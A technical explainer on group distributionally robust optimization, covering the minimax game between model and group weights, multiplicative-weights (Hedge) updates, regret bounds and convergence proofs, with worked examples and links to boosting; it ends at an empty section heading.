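# Adapting class and group weights during training with multiplicative updates: the minimax game and its convergence

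## What does it mean to train for the worst class or group?

Adaptive group weighting trains machine-learning models to work acceptably on every part of their data, not only on average. The training data is already sorted into groups. At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on each group (a number that shows how wrong the model is there) and increases the weights of high-loss groups by multiplication, so that those groups count for more in the next step. The theory comes from game theory, which treats the model and the weights as two players with opposed aims. Most of what researchers can prove about the method comes from analyzing that game.

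A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, written θ. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), searches for the θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

A model can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on part of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The ERM model was right on 94.9% of test photographs, but when they were split into four groups by hair colour and gender, it was right on only 47.8% of the worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, made up under 1% of the training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy.

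A group is any subset of the data with its own loss, such as a class, a language or a demographic group. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each client's data as a group in federated learning, where many clients share one central model. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to groups of prompts for a language model, with the negative expected reward as the loss. Training requires a group label for each example, but the finished model can be used without these labels.

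Write L_i(θ) for the average loss on group i, m for the number of groups, and p_i for group i's share of the training data. If the groups don't overlap, ERM minimizes

p_1 L_1(θ) + p_2 L_2(θ) + … + p_m L_m(θ).

So each group counts in proportion to its size, and often nobody chose those proportions. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which the groups correspond to combinations of tests. Their proportions reflect which tests doctors happened to order during data collection, and can shift as clinical practice changes.

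### From the worst group to a game

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average with the worst-group loss, the largest of the m group losses. It looks for the θ that makes this largest loss as small as possible:

minimize over θ: max over i of L_i(θ).

The long name comes from a wider family of methods, which guard against the worst data distribution in some set that the designer picks. In the group version the set contains every possible mixture of the m groups. Sagawa and colleagues prefer it to broader sets because those can yield overly pessimistic models, ones that prepare for implausible distributions. There is also a reading in terms of fairness. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, connect the objective to the max-min criterion of the philosopher John Rawls, which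 judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it. (Their real target is the lowest accuracy on any group. Accuracy moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimize, so they train on a continuous loss instead.)

Training directly on the maximum loss over groups is awkward because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Group weights avoid this problem. They are non-negative numbers q_1, …, q_m, one per group, that sum to 1 and determine how much each group counts in the training loss. The set of all such weight vectors is the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three.

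Now hold θ fixed, so that the group losses are just m numbers. The weighted loss q_1 L_1(θ) + … + q_m L_m(θ) is an average of those numbers, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches the largest when all the weight sits on the worst group. In geometric terms, the weighted loss is linear in q, and a linear function on a simplex peaks at a corner, where a single group holds all the weight. Therefore

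max over i of L_i(θ) = max over q of [q_1 L_1(θ) + … + q_m L_m(θ)].

This is the same problem as before, but with two sets of variables. One player adjusts θ to lower the weighted loss, and the other adjusts q to raise it. Because q can vary continuously, an algorithm can change it gradually instead of jumping from group to group.

### Two groups and one parameter

For example, let θ be a single number. Group 1 has 90% of the data and loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is smallest at θ = 1. Group 2 has the other 10% and loss (θ + 1)²/2, which is smallest at θ = −1.

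ERM minimizes 0.9(θ − 1)²/2 + 0.1(θ + 1)²/2. The slope is θ − 0.8, so ERM picks θ = 0.8, close to the large group's optimum of θ = 1. Group 2 has the larger loss when θ is above 0, and group 1 does when θ is below 0. The worst-group loss is therefore (1 + |θ|)²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0.

| θ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ERM) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
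| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 0 (minimax) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lowering group 2's loss raises group 1's loss from 0.02 to 0.5 and nearly triples the average loss. Training for the worst group involves this kind of trade-off whenever lowering one group's loss raises another's, though the trade-off is usually milder than in this deliberately extreme example.

With two groups, let q be the weight of group 1 and 1 − q the weight of group 2. For a fixed q, the slope of the weighted loss is θ − (2q − 1), so the best θ is 2q − 1. (At q = 0.9 this is 0.8, the ERM answer.) Substituting θ = 2q − 1 gives a weighted loss of (1 − (2q − 1)²)/2, the lowest the model can reach for that q. This minimum is 0 when one group has all the weight, because the model can then fit that group perfectly, and it peaks at 0.5 when q = 1/2.

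### The minimax theorem

Both calculations ended at 0.5. In the first, the model moved first and the weights responded. In the second, the weights moved first. Moving second is an advantage, since the second player sees what the first has done, and so in general

min over θ of max over q ≥ max over q of min over θ.

*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) proves this inequality in two lines. Establishing when the two sides are equal is harder, and a minimax theorem gives conditions under which they are. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928, for games in which both players choose probability vectors and the payoff is linear in each player's choice.

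Training needs a more general version, which Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) provides. Each player must choose from a closed, bounded, convex set, where "convex" means that the set contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The objective must be continuous, with bounded slopes, and it must be convex in the minimizing player's variable and concave in the maximizing player's. A convex function curves upward like a bowl or is flat, and a concave function is a convex one turned upside down. Under these conditions, it makes no difference who moves first.

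Group DRO always meets the conditions on q, because the simplex is closed, bounded and convex, and the weighted loss is linear, and therefore concave, in q. It is harder to meet the condition that every group loss be convex in θ. The losses in the two-group example and in least-squares regression are convex, but those of neural networks generally are not.

The theorem can fail without convexity. Suppose that θ in the two-group example may only be −1 or 1. If the model moves first, one group has loss 0 and the other has loss 2, so all the weight goes to the group with loss 2 and the value is 2. If the weights move first, their best choice is q = 1/2, the model then fits either group, and the value is 1. Calder's counterexample works the same way, with one player confined to two isolated points.

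When the two values agree, and each player has a choice that achieves them, the game has a saddle point, which is a pair (θ, q) from which neither the model nor the weight player can gain by changing alone. In the example it is (0, 1/2). With θ = 0 both losses are 0.5, so the weighted loss is 0.5 whatever q is. With q = 1/2 the weighted loss is (θ² + 1)/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The θ in a saddle point always solves the group DRO problem, and the q is the mixture of groups for which the lowest achievable weighted loss is highest. By the corner argument, any group with positive weight at a saddle point must be tied for the highest loss, because otherwise the weight player could gain by moving that weight to a group with higher loss.

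### Why the weights can't simply be fixed in advance

Training once on the weighted loss, with the weights fixed at their saddle-point values, would save no work. Those weights depend on the solution itself, and finding them means solving the other half of the game. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses (and convex, compact sets of models and mixtures) such weights exist, in the sense that the minimax θ is among the minimizers of the weighted loss. For non-convex losses there may be none.

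Practitioners often weight each example by the inverse of its group's size. This gives every group the same total weight, which is equivalent to setting every q_i to 1/m. In the two-group example, that gives q = 1/2, which is correct only because the two losses are mirror images. If group 2's loss becomes four times as steep, 2(θ + 1)², and group 1's stays the same, the minimax solution moves to θ = −1/3, where both losses are about 0.89. The weights that produce it are 2/3 on group 1 and 1/3 on group 2. Equal weights instead give θ = −0.6, with losses of 1.28 for group 1 and 0.32 for group 2. This overcorrects for the small group and makes the large group the worst one. The group sizes can't be used to predict this, because they don't appear in the minimax problem.

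Something like this seems to happen in practice. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, inverse-size weighting and group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for inverse-size weighting and 77.7% for group DRO. Inverse-size weighting, the standard correction, did slightly worse than ERM apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. But on their two image datasets, it beat ERM by a wide margin and came within six points of group DRO. It is a decent heuristic, but we can't tell from the group sizes alone when it will fail.

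A separate reason to distrust it has to do with limited data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two-class problems in which a developer retrains only the last layer of a network. For bell-shaped classes and a squared loss, they derived the weight on the rare class that minimizes the larger of the two class errors on new data, assuming that extra weight on a class always lowers its error and raises the other's. Let r be the ratio of the common class's size to the rare one's, π the rare class's share of the data, and δ the number of features per training example. The best weight is

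r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), provided δ is below 2π.

When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ = 0.2, the size ratio is 4 but the formula gives 7. The two agree only when the classes are balanced or when there is so much data that δ is close to 0. This is a reason to doubt inverse-size weights, but it doesn't necessarily favour weights that an algorithm tunes on training losses, because the formula concerns errors on new data.

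The alternative is to start with a rough guess at q and correct it during training using the observed losses. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator starts with the group shares as weights. In each round, the learner fits the best model for the current weights, and the regulator multiplicatively increases the weights of groups with high error. Sagawa and colleagues use a variant for neural networks that needs less computation, alternating small steps on θ and q.

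### A small maximum is different from equal losses

The minimax answer in the two-group example has equal losses, though equality was not the goal. The losses came out equal because lowering one group's loss meant raising the other's.

Suppose instead that group 2's labels are so noisy that its loss is 0.5 whatever θ is, while group 1 still has loss (θ − 1)²/2. The sensible choice is θ = 1, which gives losses of 0 and 0.5. A rule that requires equal losses would allow only θ = 0 or θ = 2, where both losses are 0.5. This raises group 1's loss without lowering group 2's.

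Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and object that many common fairness measures encourage it. In cancer detection, it would mean missing more cancers in the better-served group so that the rates match. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) argues more generally that equalizing error may raise some group's error without benefiting anyone else, unless the lowest achievable error happens to be the same for every group.

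Minimax training never requires this, as Diana and colleagues show with a short argument. If a model has the same error on every group, that error is also its worst-group error, so the minimax model's worst-group error is no higher. The minimax model's other groups do at least as well as its worst group, so no group is worse off than under the equal-error model, and some may be better off.

The minimax criterion alone may not settle which model to choose. In the noisy example, θ = 0 and θ = 1 both have a worst-group loss of 0.5, so both are minimax solutions. Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error under a set limit. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* instead proposes minimizing the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on.

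Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024) point out in *Semi-supervised Group DRO* that no model can push a group's loss below the noise in its labels, so the minimax criterion can lead to a bad model when groups have very different noise levels. In the example, an algorithm that raises the worst group's weight multiplicatively would keep moving weight from group 1, where it could help, to group 2, where it can't.

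## How does the multiplicative update move weight between groups?

In each round, the update multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's loss, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

q_i ← q_i exp(η_q L_i(θ)) / Z, where Z = q_1 exp(η_q L_1(θ)) + … + q_m exp(η_q L_m(θ)).

The step size η_q is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights react to the losses.

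Suppose that three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that η_q = 1. Their factors are about 1.221, 1.649 and 2.226, which add up to 5.096. The equal starting weights cancel, so dividing each factor by this total gives the new weights, about 0.240, 0.324 and 0.437.

For any two groups, the update multiplies the ratio q_i/q_j by exp(η_q (L_i − L_j)), so adding the same amount to every loss changes nothing. Doubling every loss has the same effect as doubling η_q. A group gains weight exactly when its factor is larger than Z, or equivalently when its loss is above (ln Z)/η_q. In the example this threshold is 0.53, slightly above the average loss of 0.5, which is why group 2 loses a little weight. When η_q is small, the threshold is close to the weighted average of the losses.

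### Origins

The multiplicative update began as a way to combine predictions. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a master algorithm that combines the yes-or-no predictions of a pool of N algorithms into one. The older Halving Algorithm follows the majority and discards every member of the pool that has ever been wrong. If one member is perfect, the master makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining members. But a single mislabelled example can permanently remove the best member. Littlestone and Warmuth instead multiplied the weight of each mistaken member by a fixed number below 1 and took a weighted vote. If the best member makes k mistakes, the master makes at most a constant times (log N + k) mistakes.

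Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the rule from right-or-wrong predictions to any bounded loss and named the result Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who divides his stake among friends who bet on horses and wants to do nearly as well as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, used an exponential update to fit linear models, which is why the method is also called exponentiated gradient.

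Researchers in several fields discovered the multiplicative update independently. In their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) trace a related method, "fictitious play", to game theory in the early 1950s. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past moves. The multiplicative update is a softer version that gives better responses more weight without putting all the weight on one response.

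In all of this early work a high loss lowers a weight, because the algorithm wants to follow good advice. Group DRO needs the opposite sign, since the weight player gains from high losses. Arora and colleagues show that the theory carries over if one simply reverses the sign. They also describe a use that is very close to group DRO. To satisfy many constraints at once, one gives each constraint a weight and shifts weight towards those that the current solution satisfies poorly. (Their own version multiplies by 1 + η_q L_i instead of an exponential, which in the example would give 0.267, 0.333 and 0.400. The analysis is much the same.)

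Sagawa and colleagues introduced the exponential update to neural network training for group DRO. They had found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings.

### A compromise with the old weights

Why an exponential, though? One answer is that the update solves a small optimization problem. Kivinen and Warmuth describe any update as a balance between being corrective, which means responding to the newest data, and being conservative, which means keeping what earlier rounds taught. For group weights, that balance is to choose the q that maximizes

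η_q (q_1 L_1 + … + q_m L_m) − KL(q ‖ q_old).

The first term is the weight player's gain. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), the sum over groups of q_i ln(q_i / q_old,i). It is zero when q equals the old weights and positive otherwise, so it penalizes moving away from them.

To solve the problem, put both terms under one logarithm. The objective becomes the sum over i of q_i ln(q_old,i exp(η_q L_i) / q_i). Now write q_new for the weights that the multiplicative update produces. By definition, q_old,i exp(η_q L_i) = Z q_new,i, and therefore the objective equals

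ln Z − KL(q ‖ q_new).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when q = q_new. The multiplicative update therefore gives the exact maximizer, and the maximum value is ln Z.

The multiplicative update is mirror ascent with an entropy regularizer, and other regularizers give other update rules. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, also try a regularizer based on the Tsallis entropy. Its update has no closed form, so the algorithm must solve an equation numerically in each round.

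The most familiar alternative is half the squared ordinary distance between q and q_old. This leads to an additive step: add η_q L_i to each weight, then project, which means moving to the nearest point of the simplex. In practice the projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets to zero any that would become negative. If the losses in the example stay fixed, the two rules give these weights:

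| Rounds | Multiplicative update | Additive step with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240, 0.324, 0.437 | 0.033, 0.333, 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.163, 0.297, 0.541 | 0, 0.200, 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.065, 0.216, 0.718 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 10 | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 | 0, 0, 1 |

The speeds of the additive and multiplicative updates aren't comparable, because the same η_q has a different effect in each rule. The additive step can set a group's weight to zero, while the multiplicative update keeps every positive weight above zero. This advantage is limited because a group at zero can regain weight in one additive step if its loss jumps, whereas a tiny multiplicative weight has to grow through repeated multiplication, which can take a long time late in a run.

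### Regret

Regret measures how well the weight player did over a whole run. Write θ_t and q_t for the model and the weights in round t, and S_i for group i's total loss over all T rounds. A weight vector that stays fixed collects a weighted average of the totals S_1, …, S_m, so by the corner argument the best fixed choice puts all its weight on the group with the largest total. The regret is what that choice would have collected minus what the algorithm did collect:

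regret = max over i of S_i − (sum over t of q_t · L(θ_t)),

where q_t · L(θ_t) is the weighted loss in round t.

This standard is fairly modest because the comparison is with one group for the entire run rather than the worst group in each round. Littlestone and Warmuth analyzed a harder standard, in which the best member of the pool changes from one stretch of the run to the next. Their variant never lets a weight fall below a threshold, and each change adds a term proportional to log N to the bound.

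For losses between 0 and 1, the regret of the multiplicative update from equal starting weights is at most

ln m / η_q + η_q T / 8.

The proof tracks the potential W_t, the sum over groups of exp(η_q × the group's total loss through round t). *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives essentially the same argument for the case where weights decrease as loss increases.

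1. Before the first round all totals are zero, so W_0 = m.
2. The weight of group i in round t is its term in W_{t−1} divided by W_{t−1}. The round multiplies that term by exp(η_q L_i(θ_t)), so the potential as a whole grows by the factor Z_t, the normalizer of the update in that round.
3. This growth is limited. Hold q_t fixed and treat ln Z_t as a function of η_q. At η_q = 0 its value is 0 and its slope is the weighted loss q_t · L(θ_t). Its second derivative is the variance of the losses under some weighting of the groups, and numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Hence ln Z_t ≤ η_q (q_t · L(θ_t)) + η_q²/8, a fact that textbooks call Hoeffding's lemma.
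4. Adding this up over the rounds gives ln W_T ≤ ln m + η_q A + η_q² T/8, where A is everything the algorithm collected.
5. In the other direction, W_T is a sum of positive terms, one of which belongs to the group with the largest total. So ln W_T ≥ η_q max S_i.
6. Combining the last two lines and dividing by η_q gives max S_i − A ≤ ln m / η_q + η_q T/8.

The first term in the bound arises because the update starts with no information about which group is worst, and it shrinks as η_q grows. The second term grows with η_q because a larger η_q makes the weights react too strongly to each round's losses. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η_q = √(8 ln m / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln m / 2). With 4 groups and 10,000 rounds, the best η_q is about 0.033 and the regret is at most about 83, or 0.008 per round.

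Freund and Schapire's original proof also bounds the sum of the weights from above and below, but it uses a looser intermediate inequality. Their general bound is about 168 in this example.

The proof holds wherever the losses come from. They need not be random or independent, and as Arora and colleagues emphasize, they may even depend on the current weights. Group DRO needs to allow this dependence because the model trains on the weighted loss, so every change in q affects later losses. Allowing it also lets the bound serve as one half of a guarantee for the two-player game.

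The proof does use the range of the losses. If they lie between 0 and M, the best η_q is M times smaller and the regret bound M times larger. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, so the bound applies only if something else keeps the losses in check. The best η_q also depends on T, which must be known in advance. (De Rooij and colleagues describe a standard workaround, which is to restart with a doubled budget of rounds whenever the current one runs out.)

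Better tuning can't improve the worst case much. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) proves that for every step size, some sequence of losses forces a regret of order √(T ln m). A very large step size can do far worse. As η_q goes to infinity, all the weight goes to the group with the largest total loss so far. Suppose one group's losses are 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and another's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. De Rooij and colleagues use this sequence against a rule that follows the lowest total, but it also works against one that follows the highest. From the second round on, the group in the lead always has a loss of 0 in the next round. The weight player therefore collects almost nothing, while each group's total is about T/2, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000.

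### Why the logarithm matters

Under the bound, T = ln m / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the regret per round down to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds with 4 groups and 34,500 with 1,000 groups, or about five times as many rounds for 250 times as many groups.

For the additive step, the regret is at most √(mT)/2, which grows with the square root of the number of groups, m. By this bound, the additive step needs 10,000 rounds with 4 groups, not many more than the multiplicative update, but 2.5 million with 1,000 groups. These are upper bounds, so the additive step may do better on a given problem.

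Kivinen and Warmuth found the same contrast in linear prediction. When each of 1,000 inputs is 1 or −1 and a linear rule using only one of them predicts perfectly, their bound on the total squared error is 1,000 for gradient descent and about 15 for exponentiated gradient. In their simulations, gradient descent needed roughly as many examples as there were inputs, even when nearly all the inputs were irrelevant. When all inputs matter about equally, gradient descent can do better. Regret is the kind of comparison that most favours the multiplicative rule, because it measures the algorithm against a choice that puts all its weight on one group.

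The ln m comes from the equal starting weights. Freund and Schapire's more general bound replaces it with ln(1/q_1,i), where q_1,i is group i's starting weight. This term is large for small groups if the starting weights are the groups' shares of the data, as they are for the regulator in the fairness game of Diana and colleagues. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA data, so their term would be 4.8 instead of ln 4 ≈ 1.4, and the larger groups' initial advantage in weight could take more than three times as long to undo.

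The results above are stated in rounds and assume that the algorithm sees all m losses in every round. Measuring 1,000 losses takes more work than measuring 4, and sampling only some of the groups changes the dependence on m.

### Accumulated losses or current losses?

There are two rules that exponentiate losses, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Starting from equal weights, repeated multiplication adds up the exponents, so that after t rounds Hedge gives

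q_i proportional to exp(η_q (L_i(θ_1) + … + L_i(θ_t))).

A softmax uses the current losses alone:

q_i proportional to exp(η_q L_i(θ_t)).

Hedge and the softmax give the same weights after the first round, then diverge. If the losses in the three-group example stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, Hedge puts 95% of the weight on group 3 after ten rounds, while the softmax still puts 43.7% there. If groups 1 and 3 then swap losses, the softmax swaps their weights immediately, but Hedge takes ten more rounds to return to equal weights.

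The softmax has high regret. With fixed losses, it gets 0.559 per round out of a possible 0.8, so its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 2,400. Hedge's total regret on the same losses, also with η_q = 1, stays below 1.3.

The softmax is really solving a different problem, and the earlier derivation shows which one. Put equal weights in place of q_old, so that the penalty is for leaving equal weights and no longer for leaving those of the previous round. The maximizer is now the softmax. The penalty KL(q ‖ equal weights) is ln m − H(q), where H(q) = −(sum over i of q_i ln q_i) is the entropy, a measure of how evenly q spreads its weight. Dividing through by η_q and dropping the constant, we get

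max over q of [q_1 L_1 + … + q_m L_m + H(q)/η_q] = (1/η_q) ln(exp(η_q L_1) + … + exp(η_q L_m)).

The right-hand side is the log-sum-exp function, a smooth surrogate for the maximum. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by η_q shows that the surrogate is never below the worst-group loss and exceeds it by at most ln m / η_q. For the losses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the surrogate equals 1.63 at η_q = 1, a poor approximation to 0.8, and 0.805 at η_q = 10.

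The gradient of the surrogate with respect to θ is the softmax-weighted average of the group gradients, so a training loop that recomputes the softmax weights at every step and treats them as constants when updating θ is doing ordinary gradient descent on the surrogate. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* states this result for groups of prompts.

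In the earlier example of two groups with losses (θ − 1)²/2 and 2(θ + 1)², equal weights led to a worst-group loss of 1.28 and the minimax solution to 0.89. Minimizing the surrogate gives θ ≈ −0.445 and a worst-group loss of 1.04 when η_q = 1, and θ ≈ −0.350 and 0.91 when η_q = 10. As η_q grows, the softmax thus moves the solution from the equal-weight one towards the minimax one. However, the curvature of the surrogate contains a term equal to η_q times the variance of the groups' slopes, so a larger η_q generally requires smaller steps on θ.

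A good η_q for one rule can therefore be useless for the other. With 4 groups and 10,000 rounds, a good value for Hedge was about 0.033, because Hedge accumulates small updates over many rounds. With that value, the softmax would give the groups nearly equal weights, and its error bound would be 42, even though the losses never exceed 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the softmax needs an η_q of about 139.

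*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applies the surrogate to the losses of N individual examples, in the form (1/t) ln of the average of exp(t × loss), and traces the gradient formula to earlier work on exponential smoothing. The follow-up *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the whole family, which gives the average loss at t = 0, the maximum as t goes to infinity, and the minimum as t goes to minus infinity. Using an average instead of a sum inside the logarithm subtracts the constant (ln N)/t, so the best θ stays the same, but the tilted loss lies below the maximum instead of above it. In mathematical finance the same formula is called the entropic risk measure, as *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) explains. For groups, weighting the average by the data shares p_i instead of equally gives a family that runs from ERM to group DRO.

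Some methods fall between the softmax and Hedge. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the algorithm computes weights by exponentiating a moving average of each group's recent losses, then mixes in a small uniform share. The average smooths out noise, so the weights change less abruptly than a softmax of the latest losses would. But unlike the sum in Hedge, an average doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the losses stopped changing, the weights would settle at a softmax (plus the uniform share) and never concentrate on the worst group. The regret bound proved above therefore doesn't automatically apply to this rule.

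## Why does playing the update against a learner solve the minimax problem?

Hedge's regret bound guarantees that the weight player does nearly as well as the best fixed group, whatever models the learner returns. The bound would still hold if the learner ignored the weights and returned the same poor model in every round, so a guarantee for the model requires the learner to have small regret too.

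The model player wants a low weighted loss, so its regret compares what it paid with the best single model in hindsight:

R_θ = (sum over t of q_t · L(θ_t)) − min over θ of (sum over t of q_t · L(θ)).

Write R_q for the weight player's regret, v for the lowest achievable worst-group loss, and θ̄ and q̄ for the averages of the models and of the weights over the T rounds. If every group loss is convex in θ, then

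max over i of L_i(θ̄) ≤ v + (R_θ + R_q) / T.

So if both regrets grow more slowly than T, the worst-group loss of the average model approaches the optimum. The proof is short, and Soma and colleagues give it in much the same form:

1. The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Hence L_i(θ̄) ≤ S_i/T for every group, where S_i is again group i's total loss, and the worst-group loss of θ̄ is at most max S_i / T.
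2. By the definition of R_q, max S_i = A + R_q, where A is the total weighted loss that the weight player collected.
3. The model player paid the same A. By the definition of R_θ, A is therefore R_θ plus the minimum over θ of the sum of q_t · L(θ).
4. The weighted loss is linear in q, so that sum equals T times q̄ · L(θ).
5. At the minimax θ, q̄ · L(θ) is an average of group losses that are all at most v. The minimum in step 3 is therefore at most Tv.
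6. Together these give max S_i ≤ Tv + R_θ + R_q. Dividing by T completes the proof.

Stopping the proof before step 5 gives a slightly stronger result. The worst-group loss of θ̄ exceeds the minimum over θ of q̄ · L(θ) by at most (R_θ + R_q)/T. The optimum v lies between these two numbers, so an algorithm can compute both and stop when they are close, without knowing v. Because the gap shrinks to zero as T grows, the order in which the players move doesn't change the game's value. This is the minimax theorem, which the proof did not assume.

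### When the average model is no use

In this proof, convexity enters only at step 1. Without it, the average of several good parameter vectors may be a bad model.

The usual replacement is a randomized model that picks one of θ_1, …, θ_T at random for each prediction. Its expected loss on group i is exactly S_i/T, so step 1 holds whatever the shape of the loss.

In the earlier two-group example, θ may only be −1 or 1, so either model alone has a worst-group loss of 2. If group 1's weight starts at 0.9, η_q = 0.1, and the learner picks the better of its two models in each round, it picks θ = 1 for 11 rounds while group 2 gains weight, then alternates between −1 and 1. After 100 rounds it has used θ = 1 in 55 rounds and θ = −1 in 45. Drawing one of these 100 models at random gives an expected loss of 0.90 for group 1 and 1.10 for group 2. After 1,000 rounds the larger loss is 1.01. Its limit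 is 1, which was the value of this game when the weights moved first. The average parameter after 100 rounds is 0.1, which isn't an allowed model.

Randomization can, however, give two identical patients different predictions. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, lists avoiding this among the properties that matter in a learning algorithm. The developer must also store all T models. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, averaging the models' outputs gives a deterministic predictor with the same guarantee, but it still requires storing every model.

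### Retrain fully, or take one step?

Suppose the learner retrains in every round until it has the best model for the current weights. No fixed model can do better in any round, so the learner's regret R_θ is at most zero, and only the weight player's regret contributes to the error. For losses between 0 and 1, the Hedge bound then gives an error of at most √(ln m / (2T)). With m = 4 groups and a target error of 0.05, that takes about 277 rounds, each with a complete retraining.

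Retraining doesn't have to find the exact minimum of the weighted loss. If each retrained model comes within τ of that minimum, R_θ is at most τT and the final error grows by at most τ, though even this approximate minimization is hard to guarantee for neural networks.

The cheaper option is a single gradient step per round. Let g_t be the gradient of the weighted loss at θ_t, G an upper limit on its length, and D the diameter of the set of allowed models. The learner moves to θ_t − η_θ g_t and, if that point is outside the set, projects it back. For any fixed model θ,

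|θ_{t+1} − θ|² ≤ |θ_t − θ|² − 2η_θ g_t · (θ_t − θ) + η_θ² G².

By convexity, θ_t's weighted loss exceeds θ's by at most g_t · (θ_t − θ). Adding up the rounds cancels all the distances except the first and last, and leaves

R_θ ≤ D² / (2η_θ) + η_θ G² T / 2.

The best step size is η_θ = D/(G√T), which gives a regret of at most GD√T. This argument uses convexity a second time, and drawing a model at random does not remove the need for it here.

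The total error is now at most (GD + √(ln m / 2)) / √T. For 4 groups and an error of 0.05, that means about 1,340 steps if GD = 1 and about 47,000 if GD = 10. A retraining run can itself take thousands of gradient steps, so the version with more rounds may well be cheaper. (All of these counts assume exact group losses. Sampling noise raises them.)

### Learning to play a repeated game

The proof goes back to *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), which considers a game given by a table of losses. A learner picks a row and an opponent picks a column. Classical game theory recommends the minimax strategy, which a linear program can find if the table is known and not too large. Against a weaker opponent, the learner may be able to do better than the minimax value.

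If the two play repeatedly, the learner can instead run Hedge over the rows, provided that after each round it sees what every row would have lost. By the regret bound, its average loss over T rounds then exceeds the value of the game by at most order √(ln n / T), where n is the number of rows. Against a poor opponent, its average loss can be much lower than the value. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) extends this account with bounds that hold for any opponent and any finite number of rounds, and analyzes the algorithm through the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Arora and colleagues note that Grigoriadis and Khachiyan had solved zero-sum games with the same algorithm, which they developed as a randomized form of fictitious play.

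In group DRO, the rows are the groups and the columns are the models, with the signs reversed because the weight player wants high losses. Freund and Schapire note that if the opponent answers with a single column each round, the opponent's average strategy over T rounds uses at most T columns. So with 4 groups, a mixture of fewer than 300 models comes within 0.05 of the best mixture, even if the class contains infinitely many models.

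### Boosting as the same game

Boosting turns a weak learning algorithm, which does only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. Freund and Schapire derived it from this game by treating each training example as its own group.

Suppose that for any weighting of n examples, the weak learner returns a classifier with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ. The loss is 1 for each example the classifier gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. The multiplicative update then shifts weight towards the misclassified examples, and the weak learner trains on the new weights.

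The weak learner needn't find the best response. Its average weighted loss is at most 1/2 − γ by assumption, and so the Hedge bound limits the share of rounds in which any one example was misclassified to

1/2 − γ + √(ln n / (2T)).

Once T is larger than ln n / (2γ²), fewer than half of the T classifiers are wrong on each example, so their majority vote is right on the whole training set. With 1,000 examples and a weak learner that is always at least 60% accurate, 346 rounds are enough.

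Voting lets boosting reach zero training errors whenever the value of its game is below one half. Group DRO cannot do better than the value of its game, which may be high. This version of boosting requires γ to be known in advance. The better-known AdaBoost, also by Freund and Schapire, removes that requirement.

### Multipliers on fairness constraints

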